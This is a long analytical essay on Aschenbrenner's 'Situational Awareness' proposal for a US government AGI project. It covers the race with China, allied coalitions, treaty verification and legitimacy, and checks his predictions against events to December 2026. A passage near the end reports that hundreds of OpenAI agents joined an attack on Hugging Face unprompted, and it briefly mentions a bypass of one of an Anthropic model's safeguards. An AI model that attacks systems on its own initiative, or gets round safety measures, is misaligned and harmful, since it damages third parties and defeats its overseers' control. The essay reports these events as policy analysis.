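The Gulf War can't test the claim about nuclear weapons, since Iraq had none. The coalition's aim was also limited to driving Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve more years. In Afghanistan, the United States tried to decide who governed. Its technological advantage was at least as great, but it left after twenty years with the Taliban back in charge. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, which is more like what it tried in Afghanistan. He could answer that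 robots would make enforcement easy, but he feared a dictator would have that same power.

### How China could catch up

In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese language models as no better than those of second-tier American laboratories. He compared writing China off to writing Google off when ChatGPT appeared, and thought China could compete in two ways once its government took AGI seriously.

One way China could compete was to build more. He expected electricity to be the main limit on the largest computing clusters, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Chinese chips were worse, with Huawei's Ascend 910B giving perhaps a half to a third as much performance per dollar as an equivalent Nvidia chip. But manufacturing made up less than 20 per cent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and such chips made up 50 to 60 per cent of the cost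 of a data centre, so manufacturing them was at most about 12 per cent of the total. If manufacturing cost China three times as much and everything else stayed the same, a data centre would cost at most about a quarter more.

The other was to steal the algorithms. Aschenbrenner expected that within a few years the American lead in algorithms would be worth as much as having a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but he thought a spy could pass on the essentials in an hour's call.

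According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and its advantage is growing. At a growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold gap equals two years of growth. Aschenbrenner would have found this lead less reassuring than it sounds. He warned Patel against building data centres in Middle Eastern dictatorships because the dictatorships might seize them. If a dictatorship seized a quarter of the capacity and the rest could run 100 million automated researchers, the dictatorship could run 33 million, which he thought might be enough to develop terrible biological weapons. By the same arithmetic, a country with a tenth of America's computing power could run 10 million.

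Chinese companies have also come close to the American ones, and no one has shown that they did so by stealing weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it reported was about as good at mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone could download them. If Chinese companies can stay that close, Aschenbrenner's plan for a healthy lead will be hard to carry out, whoever runs the American effort.

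### Permanent dictatorship and unknown values

Robot soldiers and police would free a dictator from needing human supporters, and Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could also make the dictatorship permanent. AI systems loyal to the ruler could check every citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection. He told Patel that someone like Gorbachev would never have risen to power in such a system. His great-grandmother, born in 1934, lived under the Nazis and then East German communism, and was almost sixty before she lived in a free country.

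He wrote that he didn't know what the Chinese leadership intended and that it might leave other countries alone. But he pointed to its imprisonment of a million Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong and its threats against Taiwan, and thought finding out would be too dangerous.

He defended democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", without claiming that American values are the best. People have often been certain and wrong. Free societies can discover their mistakes and change, but a party with superintelligence could impose its present beliefs forever. This is a good argument because someone who dislikes American values can accept it too.

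Aschenbrenner wrote that anyone with superintelligence would struggle to resist using it to crush opposition and lock in a grand plan. Doubt about which values are right is therefore a reason to keep Washington, as well as Beijing, from monopolizing superintelligence.

### Two circles of allies

In *The Project*, the later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States work with an inner circle of democracies, modelled on the wartime Quebec Agreement on atomic weapons, and a wider circle modelled on Atoms for Peace. Under that programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States helped other countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Once it was clear that the democracies would win, they would also offer China a deal.

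| Group | What it would contribute | What it would receive | Its say over the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Japan, South Korea, NATO members and other close allies | Scientists, chips and industry | A share in the project | A veto over attacks, if the pact followed the Quebec Agreement |
| Other countries, including some dictatorships | A promise not to build superintelligence, and limits on risky uses | Civilian benefits and a promise that the coalition would not attack them | None |
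| China and other adversaries | Acceptance of the coalition's safety and nonproliferation rules | Civilian benefits, noninterference and a limited amount of computing power | None beyond the terms of the deal |

The inner circle would control the whole supply chain for advanced chips, which would make it hard for anyone else to compete. Each member would also have something the others needed, so its objections would carry some weight.

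The nuclear record is mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has helped keep the number of nuclear powers to nine, far fewer than many people expected. But India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Superintelligence would be harder to share safely, since the same system might design both medicines and weapons.

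Mowshowitz found it "rather jarring" that Aschenbrenner was so hopeful about cooperating with allies and so sceptical about cooperating with enemies. Shared military commands and decades of working together are ordinary reasons to trust allies more, but even the Quebec Agreement lasted only a few years. Mowshowitz also thought China would find the proposed deal humiliating, because it would have to accept permanent American superiority and trust the United States not to abuse it. He would still have offered the deal if the United States ever had such a lead.

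The deal also conflicts with the main danger the chapter describes. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the new order would respect China and "let them do what they want". If AI police could make a dictatorship permanent, a promise of noninterference would leave 1.4 billion people exposed to that danger. The promise makes sense as a way to avoid a war, but then the purpose of winning is to protect the democracies from China, not to save people in general from permanent dictatorship.

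By May 2026, according to Dubach, no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, and the United States had loosened its export controls.

### "What's the point?"

Patel thought the United States wanted to beat China to stop a top-down authoritarian system from winning. If that meant putting humanity's most important technology under top-down government control, he asked, "what's the point?" He preferred to rely on private companies, which he thought could lead to a liberal market society after superintelligence.

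Aschenbrenner answered that he expected two or three leading companies, which would hardly be a free market. He said he would rather use superintelligence to cure diseases, but that the survival of liberal democracy would be at stake at first.

Patel's objection is too hasty, because democracies already put their armies and nuclear weapons under top-down command. They differ from China in that voters can remove their leaders and most of life is outside the chain of command. In emergencies, they have also given their governments much more control. By Aschenbrenner's figures, about half of economic output went to war production in the Second World War. The American government gave up most of its wartime control of the economy after the war.

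That precedent supports the argument only if the emergency ends. Aschenbrenner expected companies to sell civilian products once the world had stabilized, but he didn't say how anyone would know that it had. The project would also have to stop rogue superintelligences and enforce nonproliferation, and neither task has a natural end. Many of the secrecy rules and intelligence agencies the United States created in the 1940s remained after the Soviet Union collapsed.

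Aschenbrenner's reading of the Cold War also gives Patel some support. He described it to Patel as a contest between systems, with West German capitalism competing against East German state planning. As late as 1961, he said, the economist Paul Samuelson was predicting that the Soviet economy would outgrow the American one. Aschenbrenner thought people who now believed that only autocracies could build huge data centres quickly were making the same kind of mistake, because the United States could do it by burning more natural gas or removing obstacles to clean energy. If free enterprise is better at building things, a democracy should hesitate to replace it. A defender of The Project could reply that the American government controlled its nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War and left most of the economy to the market, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner proposed.

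### Altman's "democratic AI"

On 25 July 2024, seven weeks after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the Washington Post published an article by Altman called *Who will control the future of AI?* Like the essays, it divided the world into two camps. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'* (Ma, 2024) quotes him describing a choice between a world where the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one where authoritarian governments use it to expand their power. "There is no third option," Altman wrote. He warned that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would force companies to share their users' data and would build new cyberweapons.

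Altman wanted an American-led coalition too. Axios (2024) published longer extracts, in which he asked for four things:

- better security against the theft of model weights, developed by government and companies together
- many more data centres and power plants
- clear rules on exports and foreign investment
- new international bodies, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or on ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet addresses

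Nothing in this list would stop OpenAI from holding superintelligence. Altman argued that democratic AI was ahead because the American political system had "empowered" companies, entrepreneurs and academics. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

Altman had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Aschenbrenner's contrast with China doesn't refute it. Both men thought that the democracies had to stay ahead and that the laboratories needed better security. Amodei also used the contrast to support private laboratories. Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war* quoted his view that democracies must "set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. It also reported that Meta and OpenAI had relaxed their rules on military use and that Anthropic was working with American defence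 and intelligence agencies. So companies can join the contest with China without becoming part of a state project.

Aschenbrenner had a reason to doubt that AI companies would stay on the democratic side. He told Patel he had heard from several people that some years earlier OpenAI's leaders had laid out a plan to fund and sell AGI by starting a bidding war among the governments of the United States, China and Russia. He had not seen the memo describing the plan. Mowshowitz said he knew of no denial, but cautioned that brainstorming an idea is different from carrying it out. The claim about OpenAI is only hearsay, but the general concern is sound because a company's home country doesn't determine its customers.

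A ban on selling advanced AI to hostile governments would deal with that problem, and Altman had asked for clear export rules. Aschenbrenner needs his other arguments, about espionage and the chain of command, to choose between a state project and a regulated company. The contrast with China makes those arguments more urgent, because a theft or a seizure of power would matter more, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

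### People without an American vote

The contrast with China tends to hide a gap in the legitimacy argument. Aschenbrenner wrote that "as a society, we've decided democratic governments should control the military", but his "we" refers to one society. The American government answers to American voters, about one in twenty-five of the world's people, while superintelligence would affect everyone. *Against Aschenbrenner* made a related complaint, that the essays put national security ahead of the safety of humanity.

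People in Nigeria or Indonesia have no more control over the US president than over Sam Altman, so neither looks accountable to them. Some might even prefer a company that depends on foreign customers to a government that might treat them as a threat.

Aschenbrenner could answer that the same is true of nuclear weapons. Their use could kill people anywhere, and few foreigners would feel safer if American companies owned them. A government also has courts, treaties and diplomats through which other countries can press their claims. This is a fair argument that government command is better than private command, but it doesn't show that American command is legitimate for people who never agreed to it.

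The allied coalition would extend the project's legitimacy only a little. NATO, Japan and South Korea together contain about one in seven of the world's people. Aschenbrenner didn't list India, the most populous democracy, among the allies. He mentioned it to Patel as one of the countries that would try to get superintelligence to use against a rival, which for India is Pakistan.

Countries in the wider circle would get benefits without a vote, and a country with no defence against superintelligence is hardly free to refuse the offer. Brundage's plan for a project run by many countries came closer to giving them a say, though its decisions would be slower. Aschenbrenner would probably object that a project which waits for everyone's consent would lose to China. Even if he is right, that only shows that American control might be necessary in an emergency, and it would still need the consent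 of other countries afterwards.

### Was China racing?

Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party recognised the importance of AGI, and the chapter doesn't claim that China had begun a crash programme in 2024. He allowed that the Party might be incompetent or stifle the industry with regulation, but thought the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort.

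Others were less careful. When the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for its Manhattan Project in November 2024, Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that the Commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its target of a one-trillion-yuan industry was only a little above market forecasts for China, which suggests ordinary industrial policy more than a bid for superintelligence. Lovely added that he was not claiming that China wasn't racing.

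In a comment on his article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern summarized what the physicist Steve Hsu reported after meeting investors, researchers and officials in China. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. People there expected to copy any American breakthrough a few years later and make more money from it. Officials cared more about chips, Taiwan and the ageing population. This is one traveller's account, relayed second-hand, but Hsu had long talked up China's scientific strength, so one might have expected a different report from him.

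Gwern also asked what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. Other countries would learn that AGI was possible and start racing. Would the United States use that year to sabotage China's laboratories, bomb them, or sell China a licence? The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years after 1945 and didn't stop the Soviet Union from building one. Aschenbrenner's answer was to offer the deal from a position of strength, which depends on the lead being so large that China gives up trying to catch up.

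An article in Lawfare argued that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, the intelligence explosion comes close to being a finish line, because whoever starts it first may gain a permanent lead. If AI advances gradually instead, a lead of a few months has ordinary commercial and military value, and comparing the rivalry to a race is misleading. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the military analyst Paul Scharre described the rivalry as a competition to adopt AI and noted that AI accounted for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

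The idea of a race with China has also been useful to American companies. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a national commission full of industry insiders warned in 2021 that the United States was unprepared for China and called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, later helped write the paper rejecting a national monopoly on superintelligence. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* accused technology companies of using fear of China to block safety rules. The companies' interest in the idea is a reason to check the evidence for it, but doesn't make it false.

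Evidence from 2024 can't show what China would do later, and Aschenbrenner expected its leaders to change their minds as AI improved. DeepSeek's R1 shows that a Chinese company could compete, but DeepSeek is a private firm, so R1 is not evidence of a secret state programme. Aschenbrenner's proposal to protect the laboratories is worthwhile whether or not China is racing, since other states and criminals would also like to steal the models. His proposal to merge the laboratories and build superintelligence as fast as possible makes sense only if a rival is close, and it may persuade the rival to start racing.

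### Would a treaty hold?

Aschenbrenner thought it "fanciful" to hope for a treaty on AI safety, and he explained why by comparing it with nuclear arms control. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their arsenals, each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more would gain little. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be fragile, because the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. He cited the 1930s, when European countries had disarmed and Germany quickly built an air force that the others couldn't match. He thought a pause just before superintelligence would be just as fragile, since a country that broke it and gained three months might win outright.

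A treaty can hold despite the temptation to cheat if the other side can detect cheating and respond before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. Suppose the cheater needs T months to gain that advantage, and the other side needs D months to notice and R months to stop it. Cheating fails if D + R is less than T. In Aschenbrenner's example T is three months, which leaves very little time for diplomacy.

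Mowshowitz doubted that breaking out would be so easy. Data centres are large structures, and governments might monitor them well enough to notice any attempt. He admitted that he had no foolproof plan, but thought it would be crazy not to try very hard. The cruise missile that Patel had in mind would make R very short, but it might start a war.

Inspectors would need access to the computers because, as Aschenbrenner pointed out, some kinds of training look much like ordinary use of a model, and satellite pictures would not show the difference. But the deal he wanted to later offer China included a limit on its computing power, "enforced with opposing AIs or whatever". So he accepted that one side could check the other's computers, though he thought this would work only once the United States had won.

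The two governments could also agree to stop earlier, while superintelligence is still years away, which would give them years to discover a cheater. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI, proposed an agreement of this kind, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people could keep using current, safe applications. Because the parties don't trust each other, verification is central to the plan. An early halt would not stay safe by itself, since new chips and better algorithms would gradually shorten T, as Davidson's worry about stored-up computing power suggests.

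Mowshowitz guessed that if cooperation proved impossible, American unwillingness was more likely to be the cause than Chinese unwillingness. Events in 2026 offer some evidence on both countries. In September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two governments had discussed AI during trade talks, and called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that the dialogue would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the agreement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents.

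On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what he expected from the next Trump–Xi meeting, due later that month in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, but that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

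These measures don't limit what either country may train, so neither government has anything to cheat on. They therefore can't show whether Aschenbrenner was right about treaties, but they do show that two governments competing for supremacy in AI can agree to discuss its dangers. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreement limiting missiles nine years later. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, as Aschenbrenner predicted, Washington and Beijing have about four years to move from talks to limits.

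## Has the forecast come true so far?

Most of the predictions Aschenbrenner made about the technology for dates up to early December 2026 were right or nearly right. The government had done little of what he expected by then, but he predicted The Project for 2027/28, so it is not late. An event of the kind he thought would spur Washington to act has now happened, so the government's response can be compared with the one he described.

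### How he expected Washington to wake up

*Situational Awareness* predicts that officials will at first ignore the danger because few people can see where an exponential trend is heading. As results accumulate, scientists, executives and officials will come to agree that AGI is close. The first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" of AI, such as a system that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself, will speed this up. Once the threat looks near enough, the government will act all at once. In 2023, AGI went from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings and summits of world leaders, and Aschenbrenner thought a couple more years like it would be enough to make the government act.

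The forecast is hard to test early because Aschenbrenner expected the government to act late, only once something alarmed it. Until then, government inaction fits his prediction.

### What Covid and the atomic bomb show

Aschenbrenner remembered despairing in late February 2020, when New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. On 27 March, President Trump signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, which the Senate had passed unanimously. The Covid response is good evidence that Congress can approve trillions of dollars within weeks.

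The US response to Covid is poor evidence that the government would take control of AI. Governors ordered most of the lockdowns, private companies developed the vaccines, and most of the relief money went to households and to businesses and hospitals that kept their own management. A similar response to AI would bring enormous government spending and some emergency rules but leave the companies in charge. The sense of urgency also faded. In 2021 the White House asked for $65 billion to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress provided only a small part of it.

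The United States government took command of the atomic bomb project without first seeing a frightening demonstration. When it committed to a full programme on 6 December 1941, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor, nobody had built a bomb or even a working reactor. Officials acted on technical evidence, much of it from Britain, which was already at war. The commitment came 28 months after Einstein signed his letter of warning to Roosevelt in August 1939, and Szilard believed that slow and short-sighted officials had delayed the project by at least a year.

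In October 2026, 28 months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, no government AGI project existed. Anyone who dismissed his forecast for that reason could also have dismissed Szilard's in November 1941, after the same interval, though the match doesn't show what will happen next.

Aschenbrenner also picked two cases in which the government eventually acted on a large scale. Scientists have agreed for decades that climate change is dangerous, but no comparable mobilization has followed.

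### Why the military might just buy AI

One objection from 2024 is that, even granting nearly all of Aschenbrenner's premises about how fast AI will improve and how much it will matter in war, a Manhattan Project doesn't follow. Electricity also made the countries that had it far more powerful, and every tank and missile depends on it, yet no government moved its electrical engineers to a secret site. The same was true of steel, explosives and computing. Armed forces buy these things, often as one customer among many.

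Governments can do this because they need to keep only the last steps of production secret. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a country that has both still can't build one without the blueprints and engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since the state controls an unusually large share of the process.

The forecast depends on whether an advanced AI model is more like a bomb, which is a weapon as soon as it is built, or more like electricity, which people have to combine with other things. Aschenbrenner's own idea of "unhobbling" supports the second comparison, since it implies that a model needs tools and knowledge of the job before it is much use. If a model becomes militarily useful only when an army adds secret plans and data, the army can protect those and leave the model with the company.

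A defender of the forecast can point to the computing cluster. Purifying uranium was the difficult and visible step in making a bomb, and building a $100 billion cluster could be the equivalent step for AI, giving governments something to seize or guard. The comparison with electric current also weakens as models need less help, because a superintelligent system could presumably find its own tools and work out much of the context.

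Gibbons (2026) argued more broadly in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Dubach cautioned that states could control the bomb because it required uranium-235 or plutonium-239, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit. This makes early secrecy more important, as Aschenbrenner argued, but a government that acts late may have nothing left to control.

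### Leicht's narrow window

In *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, a reply written soon after the essays appeared, Leicht focused on the problem of timing. Aschenbrenner described early AGI as fairly easy to control and its failures as low in stakes, so Leicht saw little reason why it should frighten the government. But Aschenbrenner also expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year, which is too short for a slow government to set up a huge project. The government would therefore have to become alarmed well before that step began, yet late enough that nobody could doubt what was coming. Leicht thought that many chance events could upset this timing. For example, an attempt to misuse AI might fail, or more urgent news might draw attention away from a new capability.

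He also asked what the companies would do if they believed the forecast. A chief executive who expects the government to take AGI away has less reason to build it, and investors have less reason to pay for it. Companies might settle for products good enough to compete but not capable enough to alarm officials. Or they might hide their progress by saving up computing power and skipping a generation of models, or by understating what their systems can do. They could also lobby against intervention.

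Leicht's doubt about investors has not held up, since they have continued to invest heavily. His point about timing is stronger, as is his suggestion that companies would use politics to keep the government out.

### The technology and the alarm

Aschenbrenner expected AI to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's sales were running above $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in September. Neither had reached $100 billion alone, but the prediction is right for the industry and for its main chip supplier, Nvidia, which reported $89 billion of data-centre revenue in a single quarter.

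He also expected models to beat people with doctorates at "raw problem-solving" by the same date. Specialists score roughly 65 to 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. When he wrote, a leading model scored 60 per cent. By May 2026, according to Dubach, the best score was 94.3 per cent. Dubach also credited him with foreseeing models that spend a long time thinking about one problem, four months before OpenAI released the first of them.

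The alarm came in July 2026. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack was close to Aschenbrenner's second example, AI hacking by itself, although the target was a company rather than a power grid. It is also evidence against one of Leicht's claims, because the systems were frightening before most people would have called them AGI. It weakens the comparison with electric current as well. Nobody had given the agents military secrets or told them to attack Hugging Face.

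Politicians in Washington became more worried about AI. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), an AFP report, described lawmakers under growing pressure from voters to slow or curb AI. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, cited a September poll in which most respondents, Trump voters included, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. In November Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving." According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari answered that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

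Aschenbrenner predicted this sombre mood for 2026/27, but he thought officials would be asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Instead, many of the alarmed politicians want to stop the technology, while those most eager to win the race, including the president, resist new controls. He had assumed that fear and ambition would lead the same people to support the same project.

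The loudest calls for a state takeover have come from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman wrote that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left "in the hands of oligarchs", a premise very like Aschenbrenner's. When some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, which suggested giving the owners $20 and bus fare. He also objected that the companies were embedding themselves in the "Security State". That is a problem for his proposal, because the security agencies would probably run any AI weapon the government seized.

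### What the government did in 2025

For most of 2025 the administration moved away from the controls that Aschenbrenner wanted. Dubach lists the main steps. In May it scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries. In June the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November the government approved the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's best chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, though Aschenbrenner had asked whether anyone would "do the Manhattan Project in the UAE". In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a less advanced but still powerful chip in China if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

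The language of the Genesis Mission came closest to Aschenbrenner's. Trump's executive order of November 2025 compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and directed the Department of Energy's laboratories to use AI to speed up scientific research. The order did not merge any companies or set out to build AGI. According to Townhall, several leading developers have since committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to the mission. That is about a quarter of one per cent of one trillion dollars, and it comes from the companies, whereas Aschenbrenner expected Congress to pay.

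### The quarrel with Anthropic

The government had also become a large customer. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, and Claude was the first AI model authorized for the department's classified networks. In early 2026 the department and Anthropic fell out over the company's limits on military use.

Oran (2026) reports in *Anthropic, ABD'nin güvenlik talimatı sonrası yeni yapay zeka modellerine erişimi askıya aldı*, an article for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, that on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to let the Pentagon use its AI as it wished or risk losing its government contracts. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. On 6 March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Three days later Anthropic filed two lawsuits, alleging that officials were unlawfully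 retaliating against it for its views on AI safety.

By June the dispute seemed to be easing, but then the government turned to export controls. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that on Friday 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company disabled both models for every customer, as DiMolfetta (2026) also reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

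Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness, and that this didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Two days earlier it had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but it complained that this order did not follow fair, fact-based principles. The order did not keep such models off the market for long, since Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

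### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The response to the Hugging Face attack took about ten weeks. On 29 September, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety.

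The accord's title reflects a change in vocabulary. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* noted that the technology had not changed. Because the new term covers today's AI, its use does not show that Washington believes machines much smarter than humans exist or soon will.

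On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. His colleagues include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reported that the group had 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. According to the Wall Street Journal, its charter calls for ways to strengthen the government's response to AI incidents under "existing authorities". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reported that the force will not operate as a research laboratory.

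Clayton justified the force much as Aschenbrenner might have. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would make it easier for the country to deal with the risks.

The Justice Department then announced its own task force on 5 November. The law firm Bracewell's note *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's main job as coordinating prosecutions and lawsuits over the misuse of AI, including misuse by foreign states. The task force will also advise on laws that encourage innovation "without burdensome regulation".

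The latest step was a meeting on 3 December between officials and the six signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by 31 December each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each would have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day.

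### Predictions and results

The table takes the dated predictions from the chapter on The Project, with the record up to early December 2026.

| Date Aschenbrenner gave | Prediction | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI brings big technology companies over $100 billion a year | Nvidia is far above this; Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly pass it together | Largely right |
| 2025/26 | Models beat people with doctorates at problem-solving | 94.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond | Right on tests |
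| Before officials agree; no year given | First terrifying demonstrations | OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | Right |
| About 2026/27 | Washington turns sombre and asks about a Manhattan Project for AGI | The mood has darkened; many of the alarmed politicians want a pause | Half right; a year left to run |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | Leading labs merge and core researchers move to a secure site | Six separate companies signed the accord | Not yet due |
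| By 2027/28 | Congress appropriates trillions | No such appropriation | Not yet due |
| 2027/28 | Models trained on clusters costing over $100 billion; AI workers automate many office jobs | Stargate data-centre plan announced | Not yet due |
| 2027/28 | Some form of The Project begins | A coordinating task force and a voluntary accord | Not yet due |
| 2028/29 | Intelligence explosion under way | – | Not yet due |
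| 2030 | Superintelligence | – | Not yet due |

The published retrospectives reach similar verdicts, but none has much authority. Dubach, an independent blogger whose evidence stops at 21 May 2026, suggested that the political forecasts did worse because coalitions are less predictable than trends in computing power. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Anthropic's Claude check the main claims in March 2026 and Google's Gemini criticize the results. Harris supplied only the prompts, so the verdicts are Claude's, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer.

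*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, written by a forum user in mid-2026, graded eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions and counted three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that openly available models would fall behind. This matters for The Project because a government that took over two or three leading companies would control less of the technology than he assumed.

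All three assessments were written before the accord, so none of them covers what Washington did after the alarm. Congress passed its Covid relief law about a month after officials had been dismissing the disease. By contrast, ten weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, the government obtained promises. This is some evidence against the idea that a shock makes the government act immediately, but it is weaker because the attack killed nobody and Aschenbrenner expected several shocks, including the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories.

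OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their systems' attacks and paused some of their training, rather than hiding the danger as Leicht had feared companies might. His suggestion that companies would influence politics fits the record better. Townhall's columnist wrote that the industry had helped shape the accord and that it was better than years of rulemaking. When a company signs a voluntary agreement, officials have a reason to delay stronger measures.

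### Early steps, or a looser arrangement?

Aschenbrenner described The Project so broadly that many outcomes could count as fulfilling his forecast. He wrote that the national security state would get involved "in one form or another", and by that standard the accord is a plausible beginning of The Project. It has the nominally voluntary form he expected, the president has put an intelligence chief in charge, and officials are now setting deadlines for the companies' safety work.

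By December 2026, the government had not begun any of the specific steps in the forecast, such as the merger, the secure site and official protection for data centres. It was instead buying AI from contractors, restricting exports and asking companies to police themselves. Dubach thought a different version of the prediction had partly come true, through growing defence contracts and data centres that private companies built with government support. This is roughly what one would expect from the objection that compares AI to electricity and jet engines.

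The chief executives still decide what to train and how their companies use it internally. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and its own board reviews its compliance, though Aschenbrenner had little faith in company boards. Nobody can enforce the accord in court.

The government can still hurt a company badly. It cut Anthropic off from federal business, but had not won the terms it wanted by the time Anthropic sued. The June order was more effective, since it needed no new law and Anthropic switched off its best models at once. The order also covered foreign employees, so a similar one could slow a laboratory's private research, which a ban on sales would not do. The government can therefore stop a company more easily than Aschenbrenner's picture of an all-powerful chief executive suggests, at least before superintelligence exists, but it has not shown that it can direct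 a company.

These powers don't amount to a chain of command. An official told CNBC that the June order came from the commerce secretary, and Anthropic said it received no detailed explanation. Without settled rules to follow, officials decided on their own what counted as a danger, and Anthropic made its own decision to extend the shutdown to everyone.

If the task force grows into The Project, final command would probably pass to the White House, because the force reports to the president and his chief of staff. The Senate confirmed Clayton as intelligence chief in July, before the force existed, so senators never questioned him about running it, and Congress has not voted on the accord. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, the Senate would confirm the project's officials and Congress would fund it. A project that grew out of executive orders and the companies' own spending might have neither check.

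The force's report is due around the beginning of February 2027. According to the Journal, the force's charter limits it to powers the government already has. None of those powers would provide the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner expected. A request to Congress for new powers or money would be the first clear sign that Washington was moving towards The Project.
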